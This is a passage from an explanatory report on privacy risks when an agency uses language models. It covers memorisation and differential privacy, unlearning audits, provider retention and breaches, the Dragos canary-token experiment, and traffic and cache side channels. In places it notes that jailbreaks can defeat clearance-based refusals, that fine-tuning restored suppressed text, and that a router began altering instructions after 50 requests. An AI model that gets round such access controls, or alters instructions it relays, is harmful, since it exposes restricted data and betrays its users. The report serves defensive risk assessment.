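A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The second number, δ (delta), allows a small departure from the limit. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure.

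With a pure guarantee, training is at most e^ε times as likely to produce any given model with the record as without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can therefore multiply the attacker's odds that the record was used by at most e^ε, whatever attack they use, including attacks not yet known. Someone who starts from even odds that the director's emails were in the data can become at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain. This limit is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and over 99% at ε = 5. Someone who starts from a 1% suspicion can reach only about 7% at ε = 2.

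The differential privacy guarantee applies to a single record, but a secret may appear in many. If ten reports contain the informant's number, the guarantee for that number under pure differential privacy uses 10ε in place of ε. Even at ε = 1, the upper limit on an attacker's confidence, starting from 50%, is then above 99.99%. The agency could treat everything about one person as a single record, but this usually reduces the model's accuracy further.

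DP-SGD is the standard way to train with differential privacy. For each example, training software calculates a small correction to the model's weights. DP-SGD caps the size of each correction, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. Noor and colleagues tested clipping alone and the full method at ε = 5. Their results table, condensed here, shows the smallest tested number of copies at which a model revealed at least half of the values. The last column shows accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about a third.

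| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD | MNLI accuracy, ordinary to DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 copies | 50 copies | Nothing recovered | 78.8% to 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 copies | 20 copies | Nothing recovered | 86.5% to 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 copies | 50 copies | Nothing recovered | 74.6% to 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached at 50 | Not reached at 50 | Nothing recovered | 54.1% to 32.4% |

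Clipping alone was unreliable, and for Gemma 3 it raised recovery at 50 copies from 62% to 83%. With full DP-SGD, the researchers recovered none of the values in 9,600 attempts, and they still recovered none when they drew ten random samples per value. The formal guarantee at 50 copies and ε = 5 is far too weak to explain this result. The experiment shows that DP-SGD defeated these particular attacks, but a better attack might still succeed.

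The loss of accuracy may be somewhat overstated. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for every method, while Szep and colleagues say that private training often needs higher rates, larger batches and more time. The privately trained models may therefore have leaked less partly because they had learned less. On the hospital summaries, Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut the output of names from the archive by over 60%, but training was unstable and the results varied considerably between runs.

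#### VaultGemma

Google has also trained a model this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 770 English words. It treats repeated sequences as separate units, and the sampling could include one document up to seven times. The ceiling for a fact that appears in several sequences is therefore much higher than the 88% implied by ε = 2.

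The researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no memorised continuations, whereas every other Gemma model they tested had memorised some. But VaultGemma was much less capable than the ordinary Gemma 3 1B. It answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, against 39.8%, and scored 51.8% on an easy science test, against 71.3%. Sinha and colleagues judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. According to *VaultGemma*, Google Research's post announcing the model, private training is also less stable and needs much larger batches and more computation.

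The guarantee covers only the data from the original training. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 46% of the values that Noor and colleagues had repeated 50 times. An agency that fine-tunes it on restricted reports would have to apply differential privacy to those reports as well. In later work from Google, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented a workflow for privately fine-tuning Gemma models. Noor and colleagues still used the 2025 VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining.

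### Deleting a record after training

If a court orders the agency to delete a report, the agency can remove the file from a database and check that it is gone. A model trained on the report has no separate file to remove, because the training made small changes to many weights, and training on other reports changed the same weights. Deleting the original document leaves those changes in place.

The clean way to remove a record is to train again from the original model without it. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this retraining by adjusting the trained model until it behaves as if the record had never been in its training data. UnDial, the method that Szep and colleagues tested, trains the model to give lower scores to the tokens it should forget. They applied UnDial to one group of names and measured the leakage of different names, so their generally favourable results show that it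 can make a model less likely to give out names, but not that it can erase a particular patient from the model.

An auditor could check an erasure by trying to extract the record, but a failed extraction is weak evidence that the record is gone. Wang and colleagues note that another common check is membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data. On Chen and colleagues' figures, a test that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training data misses about 85% of those in it, so most records would appear to have been erased even if the agency had deleted nothing.

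The auditor also has to distinguish erased text from suppressed text. Liu and colleagues' experiments with Llama showed that fine-tuning on other books could make the model reproduce novels that alignment had suppressed. An unlearning method that only lowers the scores for certain words might fail in the same way, so the audit should include an attempt to restore the text by further training. Even if the text has been erased, the informant's number may remain in the model because it was in nine other reports that nobody asked the agency to delete.

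Retraining a fine-tuned model is often affordable. The agency can keep the original model and a list of the reports in each training run. With LoRA, the agency can store the additional weights separately, then discard them and train a new set without the deleted report. It can then demonstrate the deletion with a record of what went into the new run, which is much easier to check than the old model's behaviour. The agency also has to delete any remaining copies of the old weights.

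### Weights have no compartments

Agencies restrict documents by clearance level and by need to know. A file server can enforce these restrictions because it checks who is asking before it opens a file. A model uses the same weights to answer everyone, and those weights don't record who may see which information. If an agency trains one model on reports about both fraud and terrorism, an analyst cleared only for the fraud reports is querying weights that encode both.

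The agency might tell the model each user's clearance in the system prompt and train it to refuse requests for material the user isn't cleared to see. This depends on the model's behaviour, which jailbreaks can change, and on the model recognising restricted material in every form. In the fine-tuned models that Liu and colleagues tested, answers about one part of a book often contained memorised text from another part. Prompts about 23 separate excerpts of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all produced the same passage. The agency's model could likewise answer an innocent question about fraud with a sentence from a terrorism file, and the analyst might not realise where it came from. The safe rule is to apply every restriction on the training data to the model itself and give access only to people cleared for all of that data.

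One way to apply this rule is to train a separate model for each level of clearance. With three levels, the agency needs three models, each trained on reports at its own level and below. An analyst with the lowest clearance then cannot extract a top-level report, whatever the prompt, because the analyst's model never trained on it. Need-to-know groups are harder to accommodate. Ten groups that staff can join in any combination give 1,023 possible sets of permissions, too many for the agency to train a model for each. Models also need retraining when reports change level, and an analyst who moves to a new post may need a different model.

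Retrieval keeps the reports out of the weights, and the application can check the reader's permissions before it copies a passage into the prompt. One model can then serve every group. If the agency withdraws an analyst's access, the change can take effect with the next question. Removing a report from the document store and its search index stops the model from using it in new answers. This protection depends on accurate document permissions and on the application keeping each reader's prompts and saved answers from other readers. Retrieval also sends the report's exact words through every system that handles the request.

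Fine-tuning is still useful for things that retrieval does poorly, such as teaching a model the agency's format and vocabulary. The agency can fine-tune on reports that every user is already allowed to read, and use retrieval to supply names, numbers and case details. If the only suitable examples are restricted, it can remove identifying details before training and train with differential privacy, but it should still limit access to the finished model to people cleared for the source reports.

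## Prompts and conversations exposed by providers and intermediaries

The risk to a prompt and any passages added by retrieval depends on what the companies that handle them store, how well they protect that data, and whether anyone can read the text in transit.

### What providers keep

Companies keep prompts for several reasons. Chat applications save conversations so that users can return to them. Safety staff check recent prompts for abuse, because a request that seems harmless alone may look suspicious when read with earlier ones. Engineers investigating a failure want to see the input that caused it, and developers may want to train models on conversations. Providers don't need to keep the text for billing, which requires only a token count.

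Retention periods vary widely. According to its 2025 API documentation, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumer conversations for five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Companies revise these terms often, and business contracts usually differ from consumer ones, so the agency has to check its own contract. A court can also order a provider to keep material it would normally delete.

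The longer a provider keeps prompts, the more an intruder can find in storage. If an agency sends 500 prompts a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, someone who copies the store takes about 15,000 prompts. If the provider keeps them for five years, the number could exceed 900,000.

A provider that promises not to train on prompts may still store them. In May 2026, *Providers*, the router OpenRouter's list of companies it can send prompts to, labelled both OpenAI and MiniMax "No training" but gave neither a zero data retention label. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that customers who turn off training in their OpenRouter account settings avoid providers that train on prompts, but their prompts can still go to providers that store them. To exclude those too, customers have to change a separate data-collection setting, which allows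 storage by default, or request zero data retention.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Under zero data retention, a provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after it has processed a request. If it keeps this promise, an intruder who copies its storage finds no old prompts from the agency. The provider also has no saved text for its employees to browse or for training models later.

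The provider has to hold each prompt in memory while the model processes it, and on an ordinary server that memory is unencrypted. An intruder who controls the server can copy prompts as they arrive. At 500 prompts a day, an intruder who stays for two days gets about 1,000, whatever the retention setting.

The word "routinely" also leaves room for exceptions. A provider may keep text that it suspects of breaking the law, and some features need storage, such as uploaded files that a user can query again later. Security or network software may log fragments of a prompt even if the main system stores nothing. The agency should ask which of these exceptions the contract covers. It should also check what its own chat application saves, because the provider's promise doesn't apply to those copies.

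### Software faults

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library its servers used to fetch user data from a cache (a fast temporary store). The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. If a user cancelled a request after the server had sent it but before the reply arrived, the reply could remain in the connection and go to the next user whose request used that connection.

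Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI said the fault could have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. It worked with the library's maintainers to fix the library and added a check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it.

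The exposure required no attack on ChatGPT, and the people who saw the titles were ordinary users who had done nothing wrong. The fault was fixed long ago, but most hosted services still serve many customers from shared machines and depend on similar checks.

### Sharing features

Chat applications often let a user create a web link to a conversation. Anyone with the link can read the conversation without logging in. Search engines can list the page if their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, find the link and the site has not blocked them.

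In the summer of 2025, people found shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations through Google. ChatGPT had offered users a checkbox to make a shared conversation discoverable, and many evidently hadn't understood what it did. Cybernews reported in *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* that OpenAI removed the feature. Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, and that users who pressed the share button weren't warned that search engines might list them. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Claude conversations had also appeared in search engines.

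These cases are less serious than a break-in because the users had chosen to share something, but someone who sends a link to one colleague has not agreed to publish the conversation. An analyst should treat sharing a link as publishing the conversation, and an agency can disable the feature where the application allows it. Withdrawing a link stops new visitors but does not remove copies that search engines and archives have already made.

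People also publish logs of their work with models for other programmers to study, and some of these logs contain sensitive data that the people publishing them can't see. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that researchers recovered passwords and API keys from encrypted reasoning traces in public logs.

### Open storage

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese model developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations and API keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed access to the database after Wiz reported the exposure. Because the fault was in the database and not the model, a customer could not have discovered it by testing the chatbot.

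A similar case shows why keeping logs only briefly gives less protection than it seems to. Vyro AI, a Pakistani company with several popular chat and image apps, left a server open that held two to seven days of logs at a time. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the server in mid-February, but researchers from the news site Cybernews did not find it until 22 April. Someone who copied the logs every two days could have collected about two months of prompts. The logs also contained login tokens, which an attacker could have used to take over accounts and read their complete chat histories, including conversations much older than the logs.

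The largest of these exposures came from 302.ai, a Hong Kong intermediary that gives customers access to models from many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai left 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes) in a publicly accessible storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Most of that volume was images, video and audio. The more sensitive part was over 144,000 chat logs with users' prompts, the model's replies and timestamps. Some included home addresses, birth dates and contact details. More than 26,000 compressed archives also held conversations and their attached files. The exposure affected companies as well as private users. The researchers found logs from one manufacturer's customer support chatbot, whose users may never have heard of 302.ai.

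Cybernews discovered the files on 2 August 2026, notified the company on 11 August and saw that they were closed on 8 September. The files were open for at least 37 days, including 28 after the warning. Cybernews has no evidence that criminals copied them, but an outside researcher usually cannot see who else has downloaded files from an open store.

The reseller 302.ai kept the logs, so a customer who checked only OpenAI's or Anthropic's privacy terms would have checked the wrong company. Even a model developer with good security cannot protect a copy held by a reseller.

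### Software that sends more than the user asked

In each of these cases, the company exposed text that users had knowingly submitted. In July 2026, however, xAI's Grok coding agent was uploading whole repositories, more than its users had asked it to send. A repository is a folder that holds a project's files, usually with their earlier versions. Those earlier versions may contain passwords that someone deleted from the current files years ago. A programmer who asks about one file might check it for secrets first, but would have no reason to check the thousands of others.

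Coding agents send a good deal of sensitive material even in normal use. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) reports that the researchers who had tested 428 routers also set up decoys, which were weakly protected relay services on 20 internet domains. Strangers found the decoys and added them to working routes. About two billion tokens of other people's traffic then passed through the decoys, including 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the researchers found 99 credentials. The programmers using Codex had probably chosen only the first service in the chain, since customers typically cannot see the services beyond it.

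Applications also send information to suppliers that never handle the prompt. OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to record how visitors used its website for API customers. In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel that included customers' names, email addresses, rough locations and organisation identifiers. Shrivastava (2025), in *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach*, reports OpenAI's statement that no prompts, chats, passwords or API keys were exposed. The stolen details still reveal who uses the service, and could help someone write a convincing false email to staff at an agency that uses the API. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach.

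### The Dragos experiment

Outsiders normally learn of an exposure when a researcher happens to find an open server or a company discloses a breach. To look for leaks directly, Moore and his team at Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, and the team waited to see whether anyone used them.

Security researchers call such a planted secret a canary token. The prompts contained one-time web addresses, false logins and keys to real but empty accounts at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. If someone later tried a key, the team could look up the prompt it came from and the route the prompt had taken.

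#### Theft from providers

The planted secrets revealed break-ins at at least three providers. The earliest began in mid-July, and strangers were still using the planted keys and links in November, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

In the largest case, thieves took around 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. During a few short periods, they captured every request that Dragos sent to that provider. They tried some keys within hours, then made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems, checking whether the accounts held files or stored passwords and attempting to switch on Amazon's hosted AI models. They also tried to create new users in the accounts, which would have let them return after the owner cancelled the stolen key.

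The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them. Secrets in those requests could not have leaked through a model's answer, so Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems. The test prompts arrived among those of real customers, and an attacker copying everything at that point would have had no obvious way to tell them apart. Dragos did not observe the theft of real customers' prompts, but Cybernews reasonably calls it almost certain.

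At the other two providers, the attackers took only some of the requests, including some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. The setting failed to protect those prompts from theft, but the providers may still have kept their promise not to store them, because an attacker can copy a prompt during processing.

#### Resellers reading prompts

Dragos also tested a marketplace in which independent resellers compete to answer requests and the lowest price wins. A reseller can keep every prompt it receives by turning on ordinary logging, without exploiting any flaw. To find out which resellers were using the prompts they received, Moore sent requests to the same model through different resellers, changing only the secret in each request. If only the secret sent through one reseller was later used, the model and the marketplace as a whole were unlikely to be the source of the leak.

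Some resellers' prompts led to login attempts. These seemed to come from individuals on home internet connections, who tried to get into Dragos's test servers one attempt at a time. Dragos has not named the marketplace. The reseller problem is less serious than the break-ins in security engineering terms, but an agency is probably more likely to run into it. An agency that always bought the cheapest offer would send restricted text to whichever reseller had the strongest reason to undercut the others.

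#### Links opened after private requests

With the web addresses, unlike the keys, Dragos could detect a visit even if nobody attempted a break-in. Systems belonging to one Chinese AI laboratory opened the addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The marking clearly did not stop the visits, but the higher share does not necessarily mean that it attracted attention, because the marked prompts may have travelled by different routes.

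Some US companies resold this laboratory's models, and requests sent through them led to the same visits. An agency that chose a US host to keep its text in the country could therefore have sent it to China. Cybernews quotes Dragos as saying that one planted link ended up in an internal company chat in China and that some addresses received visits months after a single request. Dragos also recorded large US providers visiting addresses some time after the requests.

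Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* describes how a team tried to find out who handled prompts along the way. The team studied nested error messages, which can reveal several companies' systems in one reply, and watched which machines fetched images linked in a prompt. They mapped roughly 2,000 routes, and hundreds of these included a system they could not identify.

### What a planted secret can prove

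The keys are too long and random to guess, so if a stranger uses one, someone must have obtained it from the prompt or from Dragos. A theft of Dragos's list would probably have exposed keys sent to many providers, but the stolen keys had been sent to particular providers and, in the largest case, during short periods. This is strong evidence that someone copied prompts from those routes.

The evidence is weaker on who copied the prompts. A secret identifies the route a prompt took, but if a router, a reseller and a host all handled the prompt, any of them could have leaked it. Moore's comparison of resellers narrows the possibilities because the routes differed in only one known respect. In other cases, the hundreds of unidentified systems make the source of the leak harder to identify.

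The type of secret also matters. Nobody has an innocent reason to try an AWS key found in someone else's prompt, but a visit to a web address may come from a security scanner checking links for malware, without any person having read the prompt. Even so, a visit proves that some system extracted the address from the prompt, and a visit months later also proves that someone stored it.

If no one uses the planted keys, that proves much less, because thieves may not try every key they steal. Suppose each stolen key has an independent 1% chance of being tried. If thieves steal 200 planted keys, the chance that they try at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If they steal only ten, it is about 10%. Moore's method would also miss a thief who ignored the keys and wanted only the rest of the prompt, as a foreign intelligence service reading government reports might. A test can miss an intermediary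 that behaves well at first, too. Help Net Security reports that one router began altering instructions only after it had handled 50 requests.

Dragos's experiment does not give an industry-wide rate of leakage. Dividing the three providers Dragos caught by the 67 that OpenRouter listed in May 2026 gives about 4%, but Dragos may have missed some leaks, and OpenRouter's list is not the list of companies Dragos tested. Providers also vary widely in traffic, so the share of providers breached may differ greatly from the share of prompts stolen. Sending two million prompts gave Dragos many chances to detect theft on the routes it used, but no evidence about other routes.

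### The providers' replies

On 22 November, three days after Dragos published its results, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It had also withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the individual connections through which a provider offers a model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter said it had notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is now adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing and checking whether providers forward requests to other companies.

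ENTER.CO's summary of the statements from Together AI, Phala and Novita shows which requests each incident affected, and when.

| Provider | Cause | Requests affected | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a GitHub credential, and an outsider downloaded samples of stored prompts | Some requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server and obtained application credentials | Requests from OpenRouter to one DeepSeek V4 Flash model | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
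| Novita | A routing error sent requests to MiniMax's own API | Some requests to MiniMax models | 28 May to 11 November |

ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* identify these as the three providers that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter linked to these providers' statements in its announcement but, as of 1 December, had not said which companies it removed. Dragos has not named the three providers where it found break-ins either. Novita's case was a routing error, which doesn't fit the description of a break-in, so the three lists may not match.

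Novita's error shows how a privacy label can fail without an attacker. OpenRouter's list for May gave Novita a zero-retention label but not MiniMax. A customer could have chosen Novita for that reason and still had their prompts sent to MiniMax, the company they were trying to avoid. The error lasted more than five months, and the customer would have had no reason to suspect it because they would have received normal answers from the right model.

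MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had turned off this monitoring feature on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from its security logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

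This explanation fits what Dragos saw at the Chinese laboratory, although it does not establish that MiniMax was that laboratory. Automatic link checkers are common security tools, and using one is much less alarming than having staff read prompts. But many file-sharing services create private links that open a document for anyone who has them, so a scanner that saves and opens such a link may obtain the document as well.

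Atlas Cloud, another company that resells MiniMax's models, withdrew its models voluntarily while it completed security tests. It advised its customers to assume that outsiders had seen any password or key they had sent to three of those models (M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash), and to revoke it. The other providers gave similar advice.

That advice works for a key, because the owner can cancel it and issue another within minutes. The agency can't cancel the analyst's report once someone has copied it. It can only warn the people named in the report and work out what the reader has learned. The automatic filters that Dragos recommends would also miss the report, because they remove text in the known format of a password or key. Dragos's other suggestions would help the analyst more. They include dealing directly with a major provider, choosing the companies behind a router by name, and running the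 model on the agency's own machines for the most sensitive work.

The agency can also use Moore's method to test a service before sending it any real data. It could write a few hundred invented reports, put a unique web address and a false login in each, and submit them through the service it plans to buy, using the privacy settings it plans to use. If anyone opens an address or tries a login, the agency will know that the route is unsafe. If nothing happens, it should keep a few such reports in its daily traffic, because the break-ins that Dragos found began at different times and a provider that is secure during the test may be breached later.

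## Inferring conversations from traffic, timing and shared caches

Outsiders can learn something about the analyst's conversation without breaking into any company that handles it. They use a side channel, which is information that leaks through by-products such as timing or size rather than through the content itself. An observer on the network can study the size and timing of the encrypted messages that carry an answer. Another customer of the same provider may notice an unusually fast reply, which suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

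### What streaming gives away

Web encryption hides a message's content, but not when it was sent or roughly how long it is. The encrypted version is longer than the original by a small, nearly constant number of bytes.

Chat applications usually stream their answers, sending each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as the model has picked it, so that the user can start reading straight away. An observer therefore sees a long series of small messages, each with its own size and arrival time. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that messages from DeepSeek's web chatbot had 102 bytes of fixed overhead, so a message of 107 bytes contained five characters. DeepSeek's model splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", which an observer would see as lengths of five and then seven characters.

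Many words have the same length, so the lengths alone don't determine the text. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on the assistant's writing style and used it to infer likely sentences from the lengths. They reconstructed 29% of the assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reconstruction counted as successful if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so one with the wrong names and figures could still count.

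An observer can more easily find out whether a conversation is about a particular topic than recover what was said. The observer asks the same service many questions about the topic and many about other subjects, records the encrypted answers, and trains a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to tell the two sets apart. Answers to similar questions tend to share phrases, layout and length, so they produce similar patterns of sizes and time gaps in the encrypted traffic. The observer can then use the classifier to look for those patterns in other people's traffic.

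### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this attack on 28 hosted models. The two Microsoft researchers had a model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, such as "Is it illegal to launder money?" They asked each model every version 100 times, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora once each. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training to test the classifiers.

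The headline figure of over 98% is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), not the share of conversations that the classifier sorted correctly. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. Making the classifier stricter usually raises precision and lowers recall, and AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test because nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering.

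McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their results table shows only 12 above that figure and one at exactly 98.0%. The highest scores came from models hosted by Mistral, xAI, Microsoft, Groq and DeepSeek. Google's Gemini models scored 82 to 84% and Amazon's Nova models 71 to 78%. For most models, message sizes alone were enough for a high score.

The test was narrow because all 100 versions asked almost the same thing. The classifier may have learned the pattern of one stock answer about the law. Someone planning to launder money, or investigating someone who had, would probably ask different questions and get different answers. But a determined observer could collect more data, and the attack on GPT-4o improved with more training examples.

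McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI changed their systems in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply. The researchers collected all their main results before these fixes.

### How many flags would be correct

In real traffic, very few conversations would be about the topic an observer is looking for. Suppose one in 10,000 is, and the classifier catches half of them. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 50 of the 100 on the topic. The number of false flags would depend on how often it wrongly flags one of the other 999,900.

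| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | About 1,000 | About one in 21 |
| 0.01% | 50 | About 100 | About one in three |
| 0.001% | 50 | About 10 | About five in six |

For 17 of the models, McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision at about this rarity when the classifier catches a fifth of the on-topic conversations. For eight models, they project the same precision when it catches half. But the test was much too small to measure such low false-alarm rates. The figures in their table imply that it included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, so "100%" means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 tries. At the 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%, which would make only about 4% of flags correct. To show that the rate was below 0.01%, they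 would have needed about 30,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

Microsoft's public account of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says that a government or internet provider "could reliably identify" people asking about chosen subjects. It also says that the precision figures are projections limited by the test data. The experiment clearly shows that topics leak, but it doesn't establish that anyone could pick out one conversation in 10,000 without many false alarms.

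### Padding, batching and decoys

Providers can disguise streamed answers with padding, batching or decoys. Padding adds random text to each message so that its size no longer matches the length of the token. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral adopted versions of padding. Batching sends several tokens together, and decoys are fake messages mixed in with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked relatively poorly.

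| Defence | Attack score (AUPRC) before and after | Cost | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% to 92.9% | Some extra data and a changed message format | Timing and overall size |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps | Size and timing of each batch |
| Decoy messages | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | Patterns that the decoys only partly hide |

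Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service no longer practical. This is more plausible than the small size of these reductions suggests, because a slight drop in AUPRC can mean many more false alarms when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the classifier's AUPRC was 93.4% for the Microsoft-hosted version of GPT-4o mini. If it was set to catch 10% of the rare conversations, only 2.3% of its flags would have been correct. It still raised no false alarms when set to catch 5%, so an observer who monitored traffic for long enough might identify some of these conversations.

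A provider's padding may also protect only part of the route to the user. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of building chat services and found full defences in only one, the chatbots that large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. Another company's application can receive padded or batched text from a model and then send it on to the user unpadded, one token at a time. The researchers tried to identify which of ten topics a conversation was about, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. They succeeded for 73% of medical conversations sent through GPT-4o's API and 92% of those sent through an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4o. An agency that buys an application therefore needs to check the connection between the application and its staff as well as the model provider's defences.

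Zhang and colleagues also claim to recover about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's prompt. This seems overstated for the medical conversations, where the prompts followed a common structure. The attackers' sample prompts were already, on average across the three measures, about 80% similar to the victims' before any rewriting. The results for legal answers are stronger, with character-by-character similarity rising from 0.42 to 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot. In both cases, the attackers had collected thousands of samples from the same application, using questions from the same dataset as the victims'.

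Padding every token to the same size doesn't hide how many tokens arrive together. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them at once, so predictable text arrives in larger groups than surprising text. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that researchers used this variation to identify prompts and answers with over 50% accuracy, even with every token padded to the maximum size.

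Newer work also suggests that a provider has to hide both message size and timing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only the encrypted answers to sort prompts into six kinds, including summaries, code and mathematics. Their classifiers were right 67% of the time, against 17% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, but the detailed results do not support that figure.) Accuracy fell only to 59% without message sizes and to 60% without timing. The researchers used small models on their own server and only 60 different prompts, so accuracy on busy commercial services may be lower.

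### Agents are easier to recognise

An agent makes many calls during a task, and each one adds to the traffic pattern. Pouryousef and colleagues ran teams of agents on ten kinds of task, such as contract analysis, clinical reasoning and fixing software. They identified the task from encrypted traffic alone about 85% of the time. When they could see only one agent's traffic, the rate was 67 to 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

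An observer may be able to identify a task while agents are still working on it. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026), a classifier given only network traffic identified which of nine kinds of task a group of agents was doing with 67% accuracy. It reached that accuracy when the agents were about 40% of the way through. An observer could therefore learn that an agency had started reviewing a contract while there was still time for the observer to influence the outcome.

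### Reused computation

Another customer of the same provider may learn about the analyst's prompt without seeing any of the analyst's traffic. Before a model writes its first token, the provider's computers process the whole prompt. The results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same results for that opening. Many providers store these results in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), OpenAI charges 90% less for reused prompt tokens on its GPT-5 models.

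If customers share a cache, a fast reply reveals that someone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. An attacker can send a guess, measure the time to the first token and compare it with the time for a new prompt of the same length. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that a model running on a single graphics processor produced the first token in 22% of the usual time when the prompt was cached.

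Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt that matched the first 95% of it from another. They compared the second account's reply times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each. Nobody else would have sent the same random letters, so consistently faster replies meant that the second account was benefiting from the first account's prompt.

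The researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Perplexity, Replicate, Fireworks, Deep Infra and Lepton. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for search. Anthropic, the eighth provider, shared its model's cache only within a customer's organisation, as OpenAI did for its chat model. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the study was published.

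Cache sharing between customers can return when they go through a router. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no sharing between accounts that used the providers directly. Through OpenRouter, he detected sharing at all three, because each provider treated all requests from the router's account as coming from one organisation. At Groq, the usage data returned with each answer showed a 100% rate of reuse between different OpenRouter customers, so an attacker didn't need to measure response times. The rate at OpenAI was 4.8%. Sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter, which acknowledged it and asked to see his code, but he describes no fix.

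### What a shared cache reveals

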